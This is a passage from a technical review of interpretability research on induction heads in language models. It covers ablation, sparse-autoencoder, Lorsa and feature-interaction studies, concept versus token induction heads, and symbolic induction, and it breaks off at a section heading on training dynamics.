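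Path patching avoids this problem by measuring effects instead of multiplying weights, but it often leaves the MLPs unexplained, as in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also applied path patching to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, using prompts about number ranges rather than induction. They left the MLPs intact when testing individual heads.

### What the heads match after earlier layers

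In a deep model, an induction head can match on something other than the current token itself, because earlier heads and MLPs may have added information about the token's meaning, sound or place in the text to the residual stream. This begins with the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small comes before any of the known induction heads. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for tokens' starting vectors and for converting the final residual stream into logits, so one guess is that the first MLP turns each starting vector into something more useful for later layers. There is little direct evidence about how this affects induction heads.

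Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, provides a clear example of matching on something other than tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) expressed the model's residual stream as a combination of features and calculated how much each pair of query and key features contributed to a head's attention score.

In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before. The leading query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. This has the same form as ordinary induction, but the head matches a sound instead of a token. The OV circuit then promoted another line break.

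In this head, only the matching was abstract, whereas Olsson and colleagues had guessed that the more abstract induction heads both match and copy abstract features. Luger and colleagues also found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, which makes sense if the middle layers receive richer information. But the poetry example covers only one head, and the analysis doesn't separate what MLPs added from what earlier heads added.

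Another head in the same model shows that K-composition happens in large models too, though not for induction. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head used it in its key, so the tokens alone don't explain the attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

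Heads that match features may do poorly on the repeated-random-token test, since random tokens have little meaning or structure to match. The author's reply below the LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* describes heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores. He and his colleagues found them by replacing the distant text for one head at a time and measuring the increase in loss. They didn't know whether these heads do a looser form of induction or something else.

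MLPs after an induction head can also change the effect of its output. In the task about the dates of a war, for example, the MLPs use the year that the heads attend to and favour later years. Some MLP neurons become active when text repeats.

### Removing the MLP in the induction head's layer

Saldaña Ulloa compared heads and MLPs in eight small models. In each one, he zero-ablated the head with the highest prefix-matching score and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated synthetic sequence. He did the same with the MLP in that head's layer. As a control for the heads, he removed 24 random heads one at a time. The last column shows how many standard deviations the top head's effect was above the average effect of the random heads.

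| Model | Damage without the head | Damage without the MLP | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

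Saldaña Ulloa describes the MLP's effect as comparable to the head's or larger. It was larger in five of the eight models. In the other three, removing the head reduced copying more than removing the MLP did, and in Pythia-410M removing the MLP slightly improved copying.

Those three are also the only models in which the top induction head clearly mattered more than a random head. In the other five, the MLP mattered more than an induction head whose removal had no clearly unusual effect. These include Pythia-70M, where the effects of removing random heads varied so much that the induction head's 1.41 doesn't stand out. Saldaña Ulloa removed only one induction head, so others may have kept copying in these models.

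Removing an MLP is also a much larger intervention than removing a head. In Pythia-70M, one MLP has as many parameters as 16 heads, or two layers of attention. Zero-ablating it can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to induction, and there was no comparison with MLPs from other layers. The same size difference complicates the comparison of heads and MLPs in the pruning of OPT-66B.

The choice of layer also limits the test. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP runs after the attention heads in its layer, so it can process the induction head's output but can't help the head find its target. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP run in parallel from the same input, so the MLP can't do either. The damage in Pythia-70M must therefore come from what the MLP contributes to the logits or to later layers, which may contain other induction heads. Researchers could test whether MLPs help the head find its target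 by patching the outputs of MLPs in earlier layers only along the paths into the head's queries and keys.

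## Splitting the output of induction heads into sparse features

An induction head can also do things that its prefix-matching score doesn't measure. Researchers have therefore tried, mostly with sparse autoencoders, to split attention layers into smaller parts that each do one thing. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features.

### Why a whole head may be the wrong unit

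In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head with three unrelated functions. It attends from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model track the width of a line. It also connects the pieces of long words, and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. A head's output has many dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small), so the head can keep such functions separate by writing each result in a different direction.

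Several heads can also share one job, so ablating one of them understates what they do together. A harder case is attention superposition, in which no single head's attention pattern explains the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers have built a toy example in which two heads do five jobs, but Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example from a real language model.

### A sparse autoencoder for an attention layer

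Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on each attention layer they studied, so that a feature could draw on several heads. They joined the outputs of all the layer's heads into one vector $z$, before the matrix $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, $z$ has 768 entries. The autoencoder approximates it as

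$$\hat z = b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(z)$ is its activation. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $w_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ and the numbers $c_i$ are learned. For GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues closely followed Anthropic's earlier work on MLPs, where the loss is essentially

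$$L = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z)$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a feature with an activation of 0.3 would reduce the squared error by 0.1. The feature would add 0.15 to the second term, so training favours leaving it out. The autoencoder can therefore miss weak signals even if the language model uses them.

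To credit a feature to particular heads, Kissane and colleagues cut its direction into one slice per head and compared the lengths:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If the slices for two heads have lengths 0.96 and 0.28 and the others are zero, the first head gets 77% of the credit and the second gets 23%. For a particular text, $w_i \cdot z$ can also be split into a contribution from each head and each attended token.

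| Model | Attention layers | Features active per token | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model with MLPs | second layer | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small | all 12 | 3 to 21 | 76 to 99% | 60 to 97% |
| Gemma-2B | layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" compares the autoencoder's output with zero ablation of the layer. If zero ablation raises the model's loss from 3.0 to 3.5 and the autoencoder's approximation raises it to 3.075, the approximation recovers 85%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate these percentages. For the last column, two of the researchers judged 30 random features per autoencoder and left out those that almost never activate. With so few features, the 80% for layer 5 of GPT-2 small has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 92%.

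### One feature for each copied token

In the two-layer model, one feature activates when induction would predict "board" as the next token. If the text contains "blackboard", for example, the feature activates on a later "black". It doesn't activate on "chalk" in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, although the model confidently predicts "board" there. When Kissane and colleagues added "chalkboard" earlier in the same sentence, the feature did activate. This is good evidence that it represents induction rather than a general prediction of "board".

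One induction head accounts for 94% of the variation in the feature's activation, mostly by attending to earlier "board" tokens. When the feature is removed, 82% of the resulting increase in loss occurs where "board" is the correct next token.

Kissane and colleagues then looked for similar features and found 586 that get at least 60% of their credit from the same head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction on one particular token, compared with three of the 500 control features, which get little credit from that head.

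Luger and colleagues question whether splitting induction this way helps. An induction head's OV circuit can copy many tokens with the same matrix, but each feature writes in only one direction, so an autoencoder has to represent one operation as hundreds of features. The dictionary for the two-layer model has 16,384 features, too few to give each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary its own feature.

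### How many heads have several jobs

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most strongly attributed to each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

That estimate depends on what counts as one job. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as doing one job lowers the share to about 85%. Head 5.10 tracks several kinds of context. Kissane and colleagues counted these as separate jobs, but say a broader description could treat them as one.

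They also checked one case without autoencoders. Removing head 10.2 damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in layer 10. This supports the idea that the head does two jobs, but they didn't repeat the test on the other heads.

### Two induction heads in layer 5

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both look like induction heads, so why does the model have two in one layer? Many features credited to 5.1 activate only when at least two tokens match. If "said Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, such a feature activates after a later "said Mrs" but not after "and Mrs".

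Kissane and colleagues tested this difference on random tokens without using the autoencoder. With only one matching token, head 5.1's prefix-matching score was below 0.3, while head 5.5's was about 0.7. With two or more, 5.1's score rose above 0.7. They also took longer matches from ordinary text and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens before the prediction, for example by changing the later "said" to an unrelated word. The score for 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

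The usual repeated-random-token test would not reveal this difference. From the second token of the repeated copy onwards, at least two tokens always match, so both heads can score well.

The difference may also explain why Wang and colleagues included 5.5 but not 5.1 in the circuit for indirect objects. In the sentence about Mary and John, the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that both induction heads in their two-layer model use longer matches, so not every model has this split between heads. The difference between 5.1 and 5.5 also doesn't show whether the many induction heads in larger models specialise in similar ways.

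### A signal based on "and"

Features also helped identify the position signal that Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain. Kissane and colleagues removed layer 5 features one at a time at the second "John". The three that mattered most all seemed to represent whether the earlier "John" came before or after "and".

To test this interpretation, they changed the names and added filler text before the names and between the two mentions of "John", but kept "John" on the same side of "and". They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from the changed text. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%, and with other replacements it kept between 29% and 68%.

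The induction heads therefore don't seem to pass on a simple distance. In "John and Mary", an induction head at the second "John" can attend directly to "and" and copy it. In "Mary and John", it attends to "went", so an earlier component may have to supply the information about "and".

### Replacing each layer with thousands of simpler heads

An autoencoder explains what a layer writes, but it leaves the attention patterns unexplained. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead replaced each attention layer with thousands of smaller heads that learn to reproduce its output. They call the method Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ from the residual stream and writes one direction $w_o$:

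$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

Only the most active Lorsa heads contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's 12 ordinary heads, with 64 active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace each layer's 32, with 128 active. To save parameters, groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. He et al. tried smaller QK circuits, but these made the approximation much worse.

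One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for "you". If "thank you" appeared earlier, for example, the head attends from a later "thank" back to "you" and promotes "you" as the next token. Its most important key features combine "the current token is 'you'" with information about the token before it, as in the two-layer circuit. Other Lorsa heads specialise in last names, abbreviations, text after "and" or "with", and Italian. Lorsa therefore also splits induction into pieces, some of which cover a category rather than a single token.

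The "you" head draws almost equally on two ordinary heads, 5.0 and 5.7. Using path patching, He and colleagues found that 5.0 contributes over six times as much as 5.7 to induction in general. Ranking whole heads by their overall contribution would therefore understate how much 5.7 matters for "you". Their result also adds layer 5 as a third candidate for the location of Pythia-160M's strongest induction head, which is disputed, although they measured contribution rather than prefix matching.

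About half of all Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M get at least 90% of their output from one ordinary head. Another quarter need two, and the rest need three or more. According to the paper's main text, only about 25% are spread over several heads, which contradicts the appendix. These figures don't settle whether attention superposition exists in real models. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 each make sense as induction heads on their own, so the "you" example wouldn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard.

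In a separate two-layer model, He and colleagues recovered an induction circuit made of Lorsa heads. They report that early attempts to find systematic connections of this kind between Lorsa heads failed.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the attention patterns of the model's original heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude Haiku 3.5 and wrote the vector at each position as a sum of features, a fixed bias and an error. If $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activations and directions at the query position, and $a'_j$ and $d'_j$ are those at the key position, the attention score before scaling is

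$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\,\big(d_i^T W_{QK}\, d'_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and their directions give 0.5 when multiplied through $W_{QK}$, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the attention score. Sorting these products shows which pairs of features add most to the score.

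Kamath and colleagues applied this to the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". They found three steps:

1. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the "Aunt" before it. The query features represent a first name, and the key features represent a title before a name. These heads write information that the previous token was "Aunt".
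2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". One part of their score favours any name, and another favours names of aunts and uncles.
3. Their OV circuits turn the "Sally" features into features that promote "Sally" as the next token.

To test the second step, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the 3 to 10% of heads most involved. This stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Later heads therefore seem to compensate by attending to "Sally" when they otherwise wouldn't, which is a form of self-repair.

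A variation with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows two kinds of matching at once. At the final "Mary", one part of the score comes from matching "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and another comes from matching the names of aunts and uncles. The mixed pairs contribute little. With invented numbers, the products might look like this:

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
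|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

A one-dimensional QK circuit couldn't produce this table. It would give each feature a single number and multiply them, so the product of the two mixed entries would have to equal $3 \times 2 = 6$ rather than zero. This may be partly why Lorsa needs larger QK circuits.

The "Aunt Sally" example is probably the closest anyone has come to showing both halves of the two-layer circuit in a large commercial model. But it covers only one prompt and doesn't examine how position affects attention, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts. The products also explain the score at only one position, but because of the softmax, attention to that position depends on the scores at all the others too. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores elsewhere. Researchers still have to look for such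 effects by hand.

### Errors, training choices and labels

All three methods leave some of the model's computation unexplained. On the task about Mary and John, Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders for layers 1 to 6 preserved the logit difference, but many of those for other layers distorted the model's behaviour. The results for GPT-2 small's induction heads are therefore more reliable than a feature-level account of the whole circuit would be. Work by He and colleagues found that Lorsa and ordinary autoencoders make correlated errors on the same tokens, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

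Training choices also affect which parts researchers find. He et al. report that most of their Lorsa heads and attention features are inactive despite their efforts to tune the training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing each group of Lorsa heads in the directions that one original head uses. Another problem is that Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, which the original model may not use. With these patterns, it failed to explain 11.2% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 12.4% when the original QK circuits were held fixed.

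*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of an average connection between features then takes 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. These explanations describe the retrained model and may not apply to the original.

Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can be wrong even when the examples look consistent. Individual examples suggested that the Haiku head that connects the parts of years handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Kissane and colleagues reduced this risk for the "board" feature by also looking at weaker activations and at cases where the feature should have activated but didn't. They found 68 such cases in a million tokens, and in all of them "board" was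 clearly not the right prediction.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) replaces such labels with rules about which pairs of input features make an output feature more or less likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for groups of directions in queries and keys that produce high attention scores when they align. Luger and colleagues suggest testing attention-splitting methods first on a few early heads that researchers already understand, because mistakes should be easier to recognise there.

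## Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B: heads that copy meanings as well as tokens

An induction head that copies one token at a time can repeat "Dursley", but it can't translate "pommes de terre" into "potatoes". The French phrase might take four tokens and the English word two, so their tokens don't correspond even though they mean the same thing. Olsson and colleagues found one head that seemed to help with translation, but didn't work out what information it passes on. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht, Eric Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University searched four models for heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They call these concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

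The title comes from a theory in psychology that people can read a word either by converting its letters into sounds or by recognising it whole. Some people with brain injuries can only do the second, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot". If language models also have two routes, removing the token heads should leave a model that gets the meaning right but the wording wrong.

### Scoring heads for tokens and for whole words

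To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues tested whether a head's output helps the model predict the second token of a word rather than the first. For each head, they:

1. Write a line of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". On the next line, repeat the random tokens and stop after "w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing all the tokens on the first line, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there.
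3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token before "w", give the head the output it had on the intact prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

In symbols, the score for head $h$ is

$$\text{concept-copying score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := a_h^{\text{intact}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the corrupted prompt, $a_h$ is the head's output at the last random token, and $c_2$ is the second token of the word or name $c$. The set $C$ contains 1,024 names of people and things from a dataset of simple facts. The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the names and measures the first token instead:

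$$\text{token-copying score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big(P(r_1 \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := a_h^{\text{intact}}) - P(r_1 \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

The replaced output is one position before "w", where the model predicts "ax", so it can affect that prediction only if a later head carries the information forward. A head that copied only "w" would contribute little. However, a head that passed on only part of the meaning, such as that the word names a bird, could also make "ax" more likely after "w". A high score therefore shows that a head passes on information that helps predict the rest of the word, though that information may not identify the whole word.

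These heads might instead copy several tokens at once, whatever the tokens are. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect on the second of several random tokens. In all four models, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for real names.

The scores are very small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B, head 1 in layer 14, scores 0.0011, about ten times the next highest score. Restoring its output therefore raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but ablations are better evidence of how much the heads matter.

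Concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. The concept and token scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its top token heads attend to "window" and its top concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather information about a whole word at its last token. Across all heads in Llama-2-7B, the concept-copying score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the end of the word, and the token-copying score correlates at 0.63 with the prefix-matching score. A few heads do both, such as head 11.2, the third-strongest token head, which also attends to "ane".

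### The vocabulary-list tasks

Feucht and colleagues then built tasks that require copying with or without meaning. Each prompt lists ten numbered words, starts a second list with the counterparts of the first nine, and stops after "10." In one French-to-English example, the tenth word is "saumons", so the model should continue with "salmon".

| Task | Example | What the model could copy |
|---|---|---|
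| Translation into English | chiens → dogs | meaning |
| Synonyms | begin → start | meaning |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | meaning |
| Capitalisation | coin → COIN or Coin | either |
| English copying | stumble → stumble | either |
| Nonsense copying | "any insp" → "any insp" | tokens |

An ordinary induction head can match the number "10." because it appears in both lists. At the second "10.", the head would attend to the first token of "saumons" and make the model more likely to output it. That token is correct if the task is to copy the list, but not if the task is to translate it.

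The researchers used 1,024 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. Except in the exact-copying tasks, they left out pairs that start with the same token, such as French and English words with the same opening letters, because a token head could get these right just by copying that token.

### What fails when each kind of head is removed

They ranked the heads by each score and mean-ablated the top ones, using averages from 1,024 random documents. They report the results as curves rather than percentages, but the pattern is clear in most of the models.

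| Model | Training tokens | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | Nonsense copying fails, but translation, synonyms and antonyms hold up | Translation, synonyms and antonyms fall, but copying and capitalisation hold up |
| Llama-3-8B | over 15 trillion | Similar, though capitalisation seems to use both kinds of head | Similar, with the same exception |
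| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | Similar | Nonsense copying suffers too |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer too | Translation, synonyms and antonyms fall much more than the other tasks |

The two ablations act as controls for each other. If removing any large group of heads broke the model in general, both ablations would damage the same tasks. In Llama-2-7B, each ablation damages tasks that the other leaves intact. The model can still copy English text after either one, presumably because either kind of head can do it. Removing both kinds together would test that explanation directly.

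The separation between concept heads and token heads is weaker for short words. Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7B damages the translation of a French word less when the word is a single token, so token heads may help with meaning in these cases. This is plausible because the word's first token is also its last.

A bigger complication is that in both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head, by a wide margin. Ablating concept heads therefore first removes the head that contributes most to representing the task, and some of the lost accuracy could come from weakening the model's representation of the instruction to translate. Ablating the top function-vector heads also damages performance on the same tasks. The two scores are only weakly correlated across all heads, so there may be little overlap beyond the top head. Repeating the ablation with that head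 left intact would show how much the overlap matters.

In OLMo-2-7B, the top token heads and top concept heads overlap more than in the Llama models, which probably explains why removing concept heads also harms nonsense copying. Pythia-6.9B also has more overlap. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia results, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens. Pythia also differs from the other models in its architecture and training data. Researchers could use OLMo's published checkpoints to look for the same fusion in OLMo after the same amount of training.

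### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The comparison with reading predicts that a model without its token heads will keep the meaning of a text but lose the exact wording. With its top 32 token heads removed, about 3% of all its heads, Llama-2-7B no longer copies a sentence exactly, even after seeing it twice. Given a sentence about a writer rereading his comments on a poet, it keeps most of the meaning but changes "many cases" to "many times" and moves phrases around. Similarly, Llama-3-8B rewrites a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

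These are individual examples. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because removing that many changes the copying without stopping it. The other models did worse. None rewrote the loop correctly, and Pythia's version of the sentence drifted from the original, although it stayed much closer with only 16 heads removed.

The models also differed when copying a whole vocabulary list. Llama-3-8B copied every word but left out the numbers, while OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of the words. Pythia still did fairly well on the scored English-copying task, where the prompt supplies the first nine answers. Those answers may help a damaged model track its position in the list.

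### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept heads copy meanings, their output for a Spanish word should also be usable in a prompt about Chinese. To test this, Feucht and colleagues gave the model five examples of translation from Spanish to Italian, followed by the Spanish for "child". They saved the concept heads' outputs at the end of this prompt. They then ran a second prompt, which asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese to Chinese, and replaced the same heads' outputs at its end with the saved ones. They repeated the replacement for each new token the model generated.

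Llama-2-7B then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", which combined the meaning from the first prompt with the language of the second. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. Similar results appeared in Llama-3-8B and with other sets of languages. The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one.

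Moving the outputs of function-vector heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved them from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of head do different things, even though they share a top head. But the two effects were clearest in different sets of languages. The function-vector outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt did not make the model answer the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt in Italian, and the concept heads had their weakest effect on the French, English, German and Russian set.

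The experiment also doesn't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If the heads carried something close to the English word "child", later layers could still translate it into Chinese. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the representations are probably biased towards English.

The heads' weights also seem to pick out meaning. Feucht and colleagues combined the OV circuits of the top concept heads into one matrix, which they call a concept lens, and applied it to the residual stream. In an example on the project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the lens connects the last token of "cardinals" with birds, sport or the Catholic Church, depending on the prompt.

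*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used a similar transformation for word arithmetic in Llama-2-7B. Subtracting the vector for "Greece" from that for "Athens" and adding "China" should give a vector close to "Beijing". The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the transformation and 47% without it. The weights of token heads worked better for spelling and word forms, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing".

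### Heads that follow a stated relation

A year earlier, *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had defined a different kind of head, the semantic induction head. If a text mentions a pen used for writing, such a head attends to "pen" and promotes "writing". This is "induction" in a much looser sense, because the head doesn't need to match the current token with anything earlier.

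Ren and colleagues studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads. They counted a case only if the head gave "pen" more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They then converted the head's output into probabilities and calculated

$$q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p), \qquad \text{relation index} = \frac{q_t}{\sum_k q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of earlier token $k$, $\bar p$ is the average over all the earlier tokens, and $t$ is the related word. If $q$ is 0.03 for "writing" and the values for all the other tokens add up to 0.07, the index is 0.3. As printed, the calculation applies the OV circuit to the vector at the current token rather than the one at "pen". This is probably a slip in the notation, but if it isn't, the index doesn't measure what the head writes when it attends to "pen".

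The highest scores for grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, were close to 0.3. When the researchers replaced the related word with the tenth token in the text, all scores were below 0.1. They also tested seven relations between technical terms in scientific abstracts, including "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

Ren and colleagues replaced each technical term with a capital letter so that it would be a single token. The heads therefore couldn't use what the terms mean, only what the abstract states about them. But the right answer is always one of the capital letters in the text, so a head could get some credit for every relation just by promoting all of them. Scoring randomly paired letters would show how much this affects the results.

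The paper reports no ablation of these heads, so its results don't show whether the model needs them. The evidence that they contribute to in-context learning comes from timing. In a 20-layer model that the researchers trained, the relation index of some heads began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, about when the model started to label few-shot examples correctly. In other heads, it rose from the start of training.

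### Heads that continue an abstract pattern

A model can also continue a pattern whose tokens are all new. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a three-token pattern and the start of a third example. The pattern's last token repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). With random English tokens, the model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

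The researchers propose that the model predicts the next token in three stages. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict the next role. Heads in later layers then find the token that has that role.

To locate the first two kinds, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules, as in this example.

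| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | lamp fork lamp | fork lamp lamp |
| Second example | tide oak tide | oak tide tide |
| To complete | moss bell | bell moss |
| Answer | moss | moss |

They moved a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head only carries the answer "moss", nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second token, the model should now answer "bell". The score is

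$$s = (\ell'_{\text{bell}} - \ell'_{\text{moss}}) - (\ell_{\text{bell}} - \ell_{\text{moss}})$$

where $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the logits before and after the change. If "bell" starts 6 units behind "moss" and ends 1 unit ahead, the score is 7. For symbolic induction heads, the researchers made this change at the end of the prompt. For the earlier heads, they made it at the last token of each complete example.

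The strongest symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of each example, as the proposal predicts. When Yang and colleagues ablated the heads of any one stage, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. Random heads would have been a more demanding control, because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter. The ablation also used only 20 prompts.

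The roles aren't completely abstract, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular tokens. A model can also get the right answers from simple token statistics. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small networks on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first relied on these statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training.

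### Four meanings of "fuzzy induction"

Researchers have used the terms "fuzzy induction" and "abstract induction" for at least four operations, which differ in what the head attends to and what it writes. Evidence that a head performs one of these operations isn't evidence that it performs the others.

| Operation | Example | Do the heads pass the repeated-random-token test? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a similar token | At "grape", attend to what followed other fruits | Yes, in the clearest examples |
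| Copying a related word | Find "saumons", write "salmon" | A few do, but most top concept heads score low |
| Following a stated relation | Attend to "pen", promote "writing" | Not reported |
| Continuing an abstract pattern | After "moss bell", repeat "moss" | Mostly not |

Researchers had already used the random-token test to select the heads in the examples of matching similar tokens, so those examples don't show how many heads match only loosely, and there may be many. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by how much they contribute to the answer's logits, using questions that share little wording with the passage containing the answer. Removing the 50 top-ranked heads from Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while removing 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method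 lowered it only to 0.292.

Some of Llama-2-7B's strongest concept heads have prefix-matching scores of up to 0.20, below the 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova treat as a sign of specialisation. Feucht and colleagues weight attention by the length of the value vector at each position, so the unweighted scores may be even lower. For example, if a head puts 90% of its attention on the start of the text, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 10% on the target, where it has length 0.9, each gets 50% after weighting. Random tokens also rarely form words, so the test contains few word endings for these heads to find. However, Olsson and colleagues' translation head passed the test, so the two abilities can occur in the same head.

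Yang and colleagues report that symbolic induction scores have a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, and conclude that the two sets of heads are separate. That is probably true of most of them, but a correlation over thousands of heads could easily miss a few that do both. Symbolic induction scores correlate much more strongly (0.82) with function-vector scores, which Yang and colleagues take to mean that the two are essentially the same heads. However, they calculated both scores on the ABA and ABB patterns, so the heads that matter for this one task would score highly on both. Function-vector scores from other tasks, such as translation or antonyms, would better test whether the same heads do both jobs.

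## Pythia and Hapax: how induction heads form and change in training

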